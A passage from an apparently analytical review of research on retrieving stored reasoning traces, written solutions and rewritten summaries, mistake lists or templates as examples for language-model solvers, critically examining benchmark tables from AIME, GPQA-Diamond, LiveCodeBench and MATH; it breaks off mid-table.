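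Muennighoff and colleagues didn't filter the collection by vote or answer key. They deliberately left wrong solutions in because they wanted to capture how the model reasons. Another model graded the 1,000 items they chose for training and marked only 53.6% as correct. Those items were mostly hard questions, so the share of correct solutions in the whole collection is probably higher, but a solver that retrieves from it will sometimes read a trace that ends in the wrong answer.

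Arabzadeh and colleagues first removed stored items that overlapped with the test questions. They compared each item with each test question by counting the runs of 13 consecutive tokens that appeared in both texts and dividing by the number of distinct runs that appeared in either. If the result was over 5% for any test question, they dropped the item. This removed about 1.8% of the data and left roughly 58,000 traces, of which about 90% are mathematical and very few involve programming.

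In one of their examples, a short problem about coin flips has a trace of 3,867 tokens, which would make eight of their 512-token chunks. For each new question, an embedding model called e5-base finds the three closest chunks in the store, and the solver is prompted to use hints and strategies from them. The solver therefore reads fragments of reasoning, and one from the middle of a trace may include neither the stored question nor its answer.

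The solvers were three models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, its open model GPT-OSS-120B, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. They answered the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, all newer than the stored questions. They also answered the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond and 202 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

### Traces against written solutions

In the most relevant comparison, Arabzadeh and colleagues retrieve either from the traces or from what they label "output". In the triples they started from, the output is a written solution, which for a mathematics problem normally includes the main steps. They do describe the outputs at one point as final answers, which suggests question-answer pairs. The experiment therefore compares a model's rough working with its own written solution, and no condition stores only a final answer. One advantage of this design is that the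 same model wrote both texts in the same attempt, so the writer and the proportion of right answers are the same for both.

| Benchmark | Solver | No retrieval (%) | Written solutions (%) | Trace chunks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025–2026 | GPT-5 | 86.7 | 81.7 | 91.7 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 53.3 | 68.3 | 80.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
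| | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.7 | 70.7 | 71.7 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 57.4 | 59.4 | 60.9 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 57.9 | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.1 | 56.4 | 48.0 |

On AIME, the traces beat the written solutions with all three solvers, by 10.0, 1.7 and 11.7 points. Each problem is worth 1.7 points, so these leads amount to only six, one and seven problems.

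The scores may also be noisier than they look, because each AIME problem seems to have counted once, as right or wrong. Arabzadeh and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem and describe each score as an average over them, which would allow steps of 0.2 points. But all nine AIME scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 60 (such as 52, 49 and 55 for GPT-5), which would be unlikely if they were averages over eight answers.

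A six-problem lead is more convincing when fewer problems go the other way. If GPT-5 solved six problems only with the traces and none only with the written solutions, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). If it solved ten only with the traces and four only with the solutions, the lead would still be six, but chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 18% of the time.

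Results with ordinary text also indicate how noisy the scores are. Arabzadeh and colleagues let the solvers retrieve from eight general sources, including Wikipedia, the programming site GitHub and a web search engine. GPT-5's AIME scores with these sources ranged from 83.3% to 91.7%, and the highest, with GitHub, equaled its score with the traces. GitHub pages probably don't teach competition mathematics, so GPT-5's five-point gain from the traces could well be chance too. Chance seems a less likely explanation for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which scored at most 60.0% with any general source, 68.3% with the written solutions and 80.0% with the traces. GPT-OSS-120B is in between, with a best score of 80.0% from general sources and 85.0% from traces.

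Part of Gemini-2.5-Flash's gain may have come from the limit on response length. Responses were limited to about 16,000 tokens, and on one 2026 AIME problem, all eight of the model's unaided attempts stopped mid-sentence before reaching an answer. Retrieved reasoning could have raised its score by helping it reach an answer in fewer tokens, as well as by suggesting a better method.

The traces may also have had an advantage in the search. The retriever embeds the stored text, so searching the traces can turn up different problems than searching the written solutions. A long trace is split into several chunks, which gives it more chances to match the new question. To isolate the value of the raw reasoning, an experiment would have to retrieve the same three problems both times and change only the text the solver reads.

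Much of the traces' lead came from cutting them up. With whole traces in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 86.7% on AIME, the same as without retrieval, and the other two solvers each scored 73.3%. Whole traces still beat the written solutions by five points with GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but trailed them by ten points with GPT-OSS-120B.

Outside mathematics, the traces had no overall lead. Averaged over the three solvers, they were 7.8 points ahead of the written solutions on AIME, 0.2 behind on GPQA-Diamond and 2.1 behind on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA-Diamond, each solver's two scores were no more than three questions apart. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the traces, but Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 17 more problems (8.4 points) with the written solutions. That gap is larger than the gain from traces over any solver's unaided score on either benchmark, though Arabzadeh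 and colleagues call the solutions' lead with Gemini-2.5-Flash slight on both.

That result is odd because the store contains very little code. Its mostly mathematical solutions raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's programming score by 11.3 points, but the model is unlikely to have found the right algorithms there. The finished solutions may have led it to stop deliberating and write the program, though the experiment doesn't test this.

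Weaker solvers gained little from the raw chunks even in mathematics. Arabzadeh and colleagues tested four smaller open models on MATH but did not compare the chunks with written solutions. Accuracy rose from 45.9% to 48.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 73.6% to 74.7% for Qwen2.5-32B. The other two models, both specialised in mathematics, got worse: OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B fell from 63.0% to 61.0% and Mathstral-7B from 47.5% to 45.0%. These changes are similar in size to the 1.6 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained from the dataset's own solutions in *GitOfThoughts*. All four models improved by 6.8 to 13.6 points when they read traces that another model had rewritten as short lists of steps.

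## Is a model's own reasoning a better example than someone else's?

In Memory-of-Thought, GPT-3.5 was given its own earlier reasoning. The traces that raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's AIME score by 27 points came from a different model, Gemini-2-thinking. A store can also hold reasoning written by people, such as the solutions in MATH and many other datasets. Results conflict on which source is best, partly because few experiments vary only who wrote the reasoning.

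### What a different writer changes

Suppose again that three pens cost £2 and a customer wants 12. One writer counts four groups of three and multiplies by £2. Another finds the price of one pen, 66⅔p, and multiplies by 12, which also gives £8. For a model that usually counts groups, the second solution is probably the worse example, because copying its method means handling a recurring decimal. Writers also differ in vocabulary and in how many steps they skip. A model's own trace matches its habits in all these respects.

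*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* proposes that an example helps most when the model can follow its steps, even if a better solution exists. The idea comes by analogy from the "zone of proximal development" in educational psychology, which is the range between what a learner can do alone and what the learner can do with help.

The argument against using a model's own traces is that they contain only methods the model can already produce. They also repeat its mistakes, as when GPT-3 misread "the rest" of the potatoes in one question after another. A stronger solver gets more of the stored questions right and may know a shorter method.

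A fair test has to allow for two other effects. Some writers produce better examples for every solver, and some solvers score higher whatever they read. The way to remove both is to have two models, A and B, write traces for the same questions and then read each other's as well as their own. If $s_{AB}$ is the score of solver A with traces by writer B, the advantage of own traces is

$$d=\tfrac12\left[(s_{AA}-s_{AB})+(s_{BB}-s_{BA})\right]$$

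Suppose B writes better traces, and they add four points to any model's score. The first bracket then falls by four, the second rises by four, and d doesn't change. An experiment that measures only one bracket can't separate the effect of matching traces to the model from the effect of trace quality.

### Hand-written reasoning against the model's own

Early prompts used reasoning written by people, which was not always a good example. *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (2022) found that adding human-written reasoning to a prompt sometimes gave worse results than leaving it out, and that accuracy depended on which explanation the prompt contained. To produce alternatives, the researchers showed a model the human explanations for all but one of the example questions and had it explain the remaining one.

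In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tried replacing the human explanations with the model's own. Their method, reinforced in-context learning, samples several reasoning chains for each training question and keeps those that reach the known answer. Prompts of this period held dozens or hundreds of examples, which would be tedious to write by hand. *From Observation to Intervention* reports that the method improved on human annotation, and in October 2026 it added its own test on two small open models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

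The test includes math questions from GSM8K, simpler word problems from SVAMP, and GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K questions. Two harder versions of GSM-Symbolic add one or two conditions to each question. The rest of the test is DROP and three short logic tasks. Scores are F1 for DROP and accuracy for everything else.

| Test | Llama-3-8B, hand-written | Llama-3-8B, own | Qwen2.5-7B, hand-written | Qwen2.5-7B, own |
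|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0 | 81.9 | 87.0 | 91.6 |
| SVAMP | 81.3 | 84.8 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 75.3 | 76.9 | 81.9 | 86.5 |
| GSM-Symbolic, one extra condition | 58.5 | 63.7 | 71.8 | 74.9 |
| GSM-Symbolic, two extra conditions | 32.0 | 36.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| DROP | 76.5 | 75.0 | 79.2 | 72.7 |
| Date understanding | 73.2 | 53.6 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Object counting | 86.0 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
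| Word sorting | 54.0 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 22.0 |

In mathematics, the models' own reasoning did better than hand-written reasoning in nine of the ten comparisons, by an average of 3.6 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. Hand-written reasoning did better in seven of the eight others. The researchers attribute its lead on the logic tasks to subject matter, because the models' own examples came from DROP, whose questions are mostly about historical events, while the hand-written ones suited the task. Hand-written examples also did better when the models' own examples came from a set of common-sense questions. On a task about humorous changes to names, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.6% with its own examples and 64.0% with hand-written ones.

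A difference in subject can't explain the DROP result, because the examples and questions there matched in subject. Unsound reasoning may be part of the reason. The researchers had a model turn each self-generated chain into a short program, put the numbers from three similar training questions into it, and ran it. They kept the chain only if enough of the results were right. With the examples that passed, which included the program as well as the wording, the two models scored 80.9 and 80.5 on DROP, higher than with the hand-written examples. But unfiltered examples in the same format reached 78.0 and 79.2, so the program text accounts for at least half of the improvement.

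The gains in mathematics may also come partly from retrieval. Hand-written prompts of this kind usually repeat the same eight examples for every question, while the researchers' method retrieves the most similar chains from a store of thousands of the model's own. If they also retrieved the unfiltered chains this way, part of the gain of 2.5 to 3.6 points is due to retrieval.

Larger models have also done well with model-written explanations. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on building an ontology, a structured map of the concepts in a field, with 3 to 300 examples. Explanations written by a model generally beat those written by people, most clearly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This supports using model-written explanations in general, not specifically those written by the model solving the task.

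### Own chains, the dataset's and a stronger model's

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* comes closer to changing only the source of the reasoning, because the researchers kept the examples fixed and varied whose chains accompanied them. They sampled ten chains per training question from each model. For the Qwen3 models, they used the first chain, right or wrong, and compared it with the dataset's solution. They also gave Qwen3-8B the chains of the larger Qwen3-14B.

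The table shows accuracy on the 540 number theory questions in the MATH test set, averaged over five random orders of the examples.

| Examples | Qwen3-14B, dataset's chains | Qwen3-14B, own | Qwen3-8B, dataset's chains | Qwen3-8B, own | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B's chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 86.3 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 85.2 | 87.4 | 89.6 |
| 64 | 88.9 | 93.3 | 88.0 | 91.1 | 88.2 |
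| 128 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 81.2 |

A model's own reasoning chains beat the dataset's in all eight comparisons. The gain was 3.0 to 4.5 points (16 to 24 questions) for Qwen3-14B and 0.2 to 3.0 points for Qwen3-8B. The researchers argue that own chains matter less to stronger models, citing plots from an earlier run with a single order of examples, in which Qwen3-14B gained less than Qwen3-8B. But when they repeated the run with five orders, Qwen3-14B gained more on number theory, so their claim is doubtful.

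They also write that a model's own chains beat those of a stronger model. In the table, this holds for Qwen3-8B only with 64 or 128 examples. With 16 or 32, Qwen3-14B's chains were better by more than two points. Both gaps are larger than reordering the examples usually produces, since the standard deviations across orders run from 0.5 to 2.0 points. The strangest result is the drop to 81.2% with 128 of the larger model's chains, well below the score with only 16. Prompt length alone doesn't explain the drop, since Qwen3-8B scored 88.5% with 128 of its own chains.

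A model's own reasoning chains helped even when they were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B made enough mistakes for the researchers to build example sets in which every chain ended in a wrong answer. On geometry, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.7 to 3.1 points higher with its own wrong chains than with the dataset's correct solutions. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 36% with its own wrong chains at every number of examples, and between 22% and 33% with the correct solutions. With chains from Qwen2.5-14B, which is better at math, Llama scored between 33% and 36%, at best matching its score with its own wrong chains.

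Wrong solutions are unlikely to teach a model better geometry, but they can show it what a response should look like, how much to write and where to put the answer, in a form it handles easily. This supports the argument that a model's own traces help by matching its habits, but it also means that much of their benefit may have nothing to do with method. The dataset's solutions may also have done harm. With them, Llama's accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 8 points across different example orders, which suggests that some prompts reduced its accuracy sharply.

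The figures also don't include a score without examples. In Arabzadeh and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B solved 45.9% of MATH problems with no examples. Geometry is harder than most of MATH, so that score isn't directly comparable to the geometry scores, but Llama might have done as well on geometry without examples as with any of the chains.

The researchers gave the larger model's reasoning chains to the smaller model but report no test in the other direction, so their results provide only one of the two bracketed terms in the formula.

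### Coding agents that read each other's notes

In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) did run some pairs in both directions, using agents that write and edit software. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the system saves a memory of it. The most general kind of memory, called an insight, has a title, a description and a lesson, and doesn't mention particular files. For a new task, the system retrieves three memories from other benchmarks and adds them to the agent's instructions.

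The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder. The scores below are success rates on a single attempt, averaged over three benchmarks: programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified and scientific coding tasks from ReplicationBench.

| Solver | No memories | GPT-5-mini's memories | DeepSeek V3.2's memories | Qwen3-Coder's memories |
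|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 54.3 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 51.1 | not run |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 | not run | 41.3 |

For GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, the formula gives

$$d=\tfrac12\left[(54.3-51.8)+(51.1-50.1)\right]=1.75$$

For GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder, it gives ½(1.5 + 0), or about 0.8. So a model's own memories helped slightly more than another model's, after adjusting for the quality of the models that wrote the memories and the models that used them. Memories from any of the models were better than none.

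Most of GPT-5-mini's advantage from using its own memories comes from ReplicationBench, where it succeeded in 11.9% of attempts with them and 4.8% with DeepSeek's, or about 32 and 13 successes in 270 attempts each. On LiveCodeBench it did slightly better with either of the other models' memories than with its own. Qwen3-Coder also did better on LiveCodeBench with GPT-5-mini's memories (78.0%) than with its own (74.0%).

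Kim and colleagues suspect that memories carry biases specific to the model that wrote them. The insights are short general lessons, so vocabulary and step size are unlikely to be the cause in their case. A simpler possibility is that a lesson drawn from a model's own failure helps it avoid a mistake it is likely to repeat.

### The same problems, three writers

A model's own reasoning has performed worst when the examples were raw thinking traces. Arabzadeh and colleagues had Gemini-2-thinking, QwQ-32B (Alibaba's open reasoning model) and GPT-OSS-120B solve the 59,000 problems in their store. They then retrieved chunks from each model's traces for the same three solvers as before. Only GPT-OSS-120B both wrote traces and served as a solver.

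| Benchmark | Solver | No retrieval (%) | QwQ-32B's traces (%) | GPT-OSS-120B's traces (%) | Gemini-2-thinking's traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025–2026 | GPT-5 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 53.3 | 68.3 | 45.0 | 80.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 52.0 | 84.8 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.7 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
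| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.3 | 79.3 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 60.9 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 57.9 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.1 | 44.1 | 42.1 | 48.0 |

GPT-OSS-120B did better with Gemini's traces than with its own on all three benchmarks, by three AIME problems, three science questions and six programming problems, or 12 of 460 in total. With its own traces, it solved one more AIME problem than with no traces, but it did worse than with no traces on the other two benchmarks.

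The other two solvers also did worse with GPT-OSS-120B's traces than with Gemini's, so the traces may be poor examples for any model. GPT-5 fell from 83.8% to 52.0% on GPQA-Diamond, and Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 53.3% to 45.0% on AIME. GPT-5's drop looks more like a fault in how it responded to the text than a result of misleading science, since GPT-OSS-120B answered only one fewer question correctly with the same traces.

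Without those two results, replacing Gemini's traces with GPT-OSS-120B's lowered the other solvers' scores by 3.0 points on average and GPT-OSS-120B's own score by 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B therefore got no visible advantage or penalty from using its own traces, and the difference between the two sets of traces seems to come from how they are written. If the two severe results are real, GPT-OSS-120B's traces worked much better for it than for the other solvers, although Gemini's still worked best for it.

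Gemini-2-thinking is older than all three solvers, so a model's ability at mathematics doesn't determine how useful its traces are. Its size doesn't either, since GPT-OSS-120B got its best LiveCodeBench score from the traces of the smaller QwQ-32B. Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that how a model expresses its reasoning matters more than the underlying problems. They caution that they have not fully isolated the effect of which model wrote the traces, and here too the retriever may find different problems when the stored text changes.

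Examples in a familiar style don't always help either. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost accuracy when their prompts contained R1's traces.

### Examples invented for the question

A model can also write its own examples when it is given a question. Yasunaga and colleagues use the term analogical prompting for their version, in which the model writes the examples and answers the question in a single response. The prompt has to ask for problems that differ from one another, because some models otherwise write the same problem three times. Given a question about two pilots both getting fish for dinner, GPT-3.5 invented three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container, then used the same method to solve the pilots' question.

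On MATH, GPT-3.5 scored 37.3% when it invented its own examples, compared with 34.9% when given five fixed examples from the dataset and 33.9% when told to think step by step. With only one invented example it scored 34.8%, perhaps because it relied too heavily on that example. Three to five worked best.

On GSM8K, the researchers also retrieved the five most similar training questions, with the dataset's solutions, and compared four versions of GPT-3 of increasing ability. One of the weaker versions scored 11% with retrieved examples and 9% with examples it invented. The strongest scored 57% with retrieved examples and 61% with invented ones. A weak model can't reliably invent a valid example, so correct solutions written by people help it more. However, the strongest models had extra help, because their prompts included a demonstration of how to invent examples.

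Examples that a model invents often contain mistakes. Yasunaga and colleagues read 50 problems that the solver got right and 50 that it got wrong. The examples were relevant and correct in 35 of the successes and 28 of the failures, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the other 15 successes, the solver reached the right answer after writing an irrelevant or incorrect example. In eight of the failures, it had followed one of its examples too closely.

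None of this shows whether an example would still help if the solver read it later. *Not the Example, but the Process* (Gwak, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares inventing an example with reading one. The first prompt has the model answer the question directly. The second has it make up a similar problem, solve that and then answer the question, all in one response. The third gives it a problem it made up earlier as a ready-made example. GPT-4.1 scored 33.3%, 39.4% and 37.4% on MATH under the three prompts. Across five models, inventing an example added an average of 4.8 points on MATH and 5.2 on GSM8K, while reading one added 2.0 and 0.4.

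These scores are low for such models. GPT-4.1 scored 48.8% on the school problems in GSM8K when it answered directly, while the much older GPT-3.5 scored 75.0% in Yasunaga and colleagues' tests. The difference arises because the prompts require the model to give only its answer, "without any solution". The invented examples also consist of a question and a final answer, with no steps. For a question about putting five distinct balls into three distinct boxes, the model might invent one with four balls and two boxes and give the answer 16.

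A model that is not allowed to show its working can still reason in whatever text it is allowed to write. Results from several variants with GPT-4o suggest that this happens.

| What GPT-4o did before answering | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.3 |
| Read an example it had made up earlier | 32.6 |
| Read an example taken from the responses in the last row | 33.7 |
| Read an example and copied it out | 35.9 |
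| Made up an example in the same response | 37.9 |

The third and last rows use identical examples, so example quality can't explain the 4.2-point gap. Copying out an existing example recovered more than half of the advantage. Even writing 50 random letters seemed to help a little, with Llama-3.3-70B going from 32.7% to 33.8% on GSM8K.

When Gwak and colleagues let the models reason step by step on MATH, most of the advantage disappeared. Inventing an example raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 1.2 points and Gemini-1.5-Flash's by 0.8. Reading an example made earlier lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 2.5 points and raised Gemini-1.5-Flash's by 0.4. These results fit better with Yasunaga and colleagues' remark that examples generated separately and then added to a new prompt did about as well as those written in a single response.

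These results are only weak evidence against stores of reasoning traces. They are relevant because a model always reads a stored trace, but in the main experiment the examples contained no reasoning and the solver could not use any of its own. Those examples did have one advantage over stored ones, because the model wrote each of them for the question it was about to answer. A store can only supply the closest match it holds, though it can supply one whose answer someone has checked.

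### Few examples or many, weak solvers or strong

The number of examples explains some of the disagreement. Qwen3-8B did better with a stronger related model's chains up to 32 examples and with its own from 64 upwards. A few solutions from another model may show the solver a better method without changing how it usually reasons, whereas 128 may shift its whole response into a style it handles badly. Retrieval normally supplies three or four items, so examples from a good outside model should work better than the solver's own, as Gemini-2-thinking's did for GPT-OSS-120B. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one pair of related models, and Llama-3.1-8B did better with its own wrong chains than with Qwen2.5-14B's even at 16 examples.

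A model's ability seems to matter mainly because stronger models write better examples. The stronger versions of GPT-3 gained more from examples they invented than from retrieved ones, and Qwen3-14B gained more from its own reasoning chains than Qwen3-8B did from its own. Both results are consistent with this explanation.

The subject of the examples had a larger effect than either factor. Llama-3-8B lost 20 points on date questions when its own examples came from a different dataset, while changing who wrote the reasoning on the same questions usually moved scores by one to five points. Three suitable hand-written examples can therefore help a model more than a large store of its own traces on another subject.

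A stronger writer could also supply sound traces for many of the questions that a filter drops from the solver's own store, such as the four in five AQuA questions that failed GPT-3.5's vote. These comparisons largely miss that advantage because they give every writer the same questions.

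## How much of a reasoning trace should be kept?

A raw trace makes an awkward example. Three whole traces from the smaller of Arabzadeh and colleagues' two stores add nearly 5,000 words to a prompt. QwQ-32B wrote the traces in the larger store, which are about twice as long. Raw traces also include abandoned attempts, which the solver may follow, and numbers from a different problem, like the £8 in the pens example.

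Even correct traces can lower accuracy. In *From Harm to Help*, accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added more examples with high-quality, full reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy improved when the solver first turned the examples into general insights and then used those to reason about the new question. On AIME 2025, this raised GPT-4.1's score by 14 points. The solver has to do this extra work for every question, whereas a store's owner can shorten the traces once, in advance.

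The way to shorten a trace that takes the least compute is to cut it into chunks of 512 tokens, which needs no model. Each chunk still contains any false starts that fall inside it. A model can instead rewrite the trace as a list of steps, a summary, a list of mistakes or a template for a class of problems.

### One trace, rewritten three ways

Arabzadeh and colleagues gave each trace to Gemini-2-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with three different prompts.

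- For the step list, the model keeps at most seven steps, each a meaningful action, and drops failed attempts.
- For the summary, it describes the solution three times in decreasing detail: an outline, the key decisions, and a single central idea.
- For the mistake list, it names likely errors, explains why they are tempting and how to catch them, and describes the right approach briefly without giving the full solution.

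One stored problem asks how many coins someone flipped if the chance of at most one tail is 3/16. With n coins, that chance is (1 + n)/2ⁿ, which equals 6/32, or 3/16, when n is 5.

| Form | Tokens | What it holds for the coin problem |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 3,867 | The full working, with its checks |
| Step list | 391 | Write the chance as a formula, set it equal to 3/16, try whole numbers, show that no other n fits |
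| Summary | 526 | The same method in three versions, the last a single sentence about turning the condition into an equation and searching for n |
| Mistake list | 630 | Warnings against assuming that only one n works, misusing logarithms, and forgetting that a single tail can fall on any of the n coins |

Across the smaller store, step lists average 239 words, summaries 261 and mistake lists 454. The summaries are no shorter than the step lists because they state the solution three times. All three prompts ask for the final answer, so a rewritten trace can still reveal it. The rewriting model receives the trace but no answer key, and Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately left wrong solutions in the collection. A wrong trace therefore becomes a tidy list of wrong steps, without the hesitation that might have warned the solver.

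Rewriting about 58,000 traces into all three forms cost $64.74, or roughly a tenth of a cent per trace. Step lists and summaries cost about $19 each, and mistake lists cost $27. These figures exclude the cost of generating the original traces, which a stronger and more expensive model had to write.

### Do the rewrites beat plain chunks?

As before, the solver read the three stored items closest to each question. The table adds scores for the rewrites to those for whole traces and chunks.

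| Benchmark | Solver | No retrieval (%) | Whole traces (%) | Chunks (%) | Step lists (%) | Summaries (%) | Mistake lists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025–2026 | GPT-5 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 88.3 | 93.3 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3 | 73.3 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 81.7 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 53.3 | 73.3 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 76.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5 | 83.8 | 80.8 | 84.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 84.3 |
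| | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.7 | 69.2 | 71.7 | 70.7 | 74.7 | 71.7 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.3 | 76.3 | 79.3 | 80.8 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 60.9 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 59.9 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 57.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 61.4 | 60.9 | 58.4 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.1 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Average | | 67.8 | 69.2 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 72.3 |

Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that rewritten traces consistently beat raw ones, but their results support this only on average against whole traces, which are the worst form to retrieve. In the table's 27 comparisons between a rewrite and chunks, the rewrite scored higher in eight, tied in three and scored lower in 16. The best of the three rewrites for each solver and benchmark beats the chunks in six of nine cases, but a builder can't know which rewrite that is before seeing the scores, and the best of three noisy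 results will usually look good.

The best form also seems to change with the task and the solver. On AIME, GPT-5 did best with mistake lists and Gemini-2.5-Flash with summaries. Those leads over the chunks were only one and two problems out of 60, and they disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with a different embedding model. GPT-5 then scored 90.0% with all three rewrites, Gemini-2.5-Flash did best with mistake lists, and GPT-OSS-120B did best with step lists instead of summaries. The results were steadier on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash did best with step lists and GPT-OSS-120B with summaries under both embedding models. That consistency makes the differences more likely to be real, although the largest of these gains over no retrieval is only eight questions out of 198.

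Rewritten traces from a bad store can still lower scores. When Gemini-2.5-Flash was given summaries of QwQ-32B's traces from the larger store, its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 77.3% to 58.1%. It scored 65.7% with lists of mistakes and 76.8%, almost unchanged, with lists of steps. GPT-OSS-120B got its best AIME score, 88.3%, with step lists from the same store.

Weaker solvers gain more from having traces tidied into step lists. The four small open models that improved on MATH with step lists scored 5.4 to 16.1 points higher with them than with chunks. Small models may be worse than strong ones at picking the useful part out of a messy fragment. The researchers didn't test summaries or mistake lists on the small models.

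### What a list of mistakes can and can't carry

A mistake list is an unusual example because it mostly describes what not to do. Arabzadeh and colleagues illustrate it with the AIME problem on which Gemini-2.5-Flash ran out of space in all eight unaided attempts. Two sets of whole numbers are "cousins" if they have the same size, share no member, and can be paired so that each pair differs by 1. The task is to find the smallest possible size of a set that has exactly 4,040 cousins.

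The solution splits the set into groups of numbers spaced two apart. A group of k numbers multiplies the count of cousins by k + 1. Since 4,040 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 101, the groups have 1, 1, 1, 4 and 100 members, and the answer is 107. Whole traces didn't help the model find this solution, but with mistake lists it succeeded in seven of eight attempts. The warnings that the researchers reproduce come from proofs about other sets, and none mentions multiplying group sizes. The advice is to test assumptions on concrete examples and rely only on the defining relationships. This doesn't supply a method, but it may have been enough to stop the model from going in circles.

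Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi (2026), in *ContraPrompt*, make their warnings more specific by comparing two attempts at the same question. The model gets up to three tries, with feedback after each failure. If a later try succeeds, another model call compares the failed and successful chains and writes a rule in the form "when this kind of input appears, do this, because of that". When the researchers provided only the two final answers instead of the chains, average performance dropped by 16% relative to the full method, as much as when they removed the comparison. So the reasoning can be useful for writing rules even if the solver never reads it. The pairs aren't perfectly matched, since the model also had the feedback when it succeeded, and some of the rules only correct the format of the answer.

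### Templates for a whole class of problems

The rewrites above keep one item per trace. A template covers many problems, so it has to drop every detail that varies among them.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Buffer of Thoughts*, built such a store for GPT-4. After solving a problem, the model identifies its type and main difficulty, outlines the general steps, and writes a reusable template of the solution, which may be program code. The system saves this template with a short description. For a new problem, the model condenses the question to its essential quantities and constraints, and an embedding model looks for the closest stored description. If the similarity is below a threshold of 0.5 to 0.7, the system treats the problem as new and uses one of three general templates. To keep the store small, the system adds a new template only if no existing description reaches the same threshold.

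Results from 2024 suggest that stored templates help most when one procedure solves every instance. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 scored 11.0% when it reasoned step by step and 82.4% with templates. The stored template was a program that tries the combinations, so the model only had to fill in the numbers. Later models solve many such puzzles without templates. On school maths questions in ten languages, where no single procedure is enough, templates raised the score from 85.5% to 89.2%.

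Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux*, extracted about 500 templates from 9,500 competition-style problems, or about one for every 19 problems. Each template has a name, search tags, a description, the kinds of problem it suits, a list of steps and worked examples. One template, for expressions containing √(R² − x²), substitutes x = R sin θ, which turns the root into R cos θ (for angles where the cosine isn't negative).

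To test the templates, the researchers took 100 of them and had OpenAI's o1-preview write 50 variants of each one's example problem. Six open models then solved the variants with and without the matching template. Templates raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points, for example from 47.6% to 75.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.1% to 95.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-32B. These gains are far larger than those from any rewrite on MATH, but the test skipped the hardest part of using a store, finding the right template, because the models were given the one made for the original problem. The results therefore measure how much a template helps when the search is perfect and the store contains a close relative of the question.

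Short structured entries have done less well with an ordinary search. In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned each trace into a card that states when to use it, what to do, what to avoid, what to check and what could go wrong. They checked the traces against an answer key, drawing methods from correct traces and corrections from wrong ones. They then compared several forms of stored text on the same 500 maths questions, using the same search and number of retrieved items.

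| What the solver reads | Doubao (%) | GPT-OSS-120B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.8 | 90.6 |
| Raw examples | 92.0 | 87.2 |
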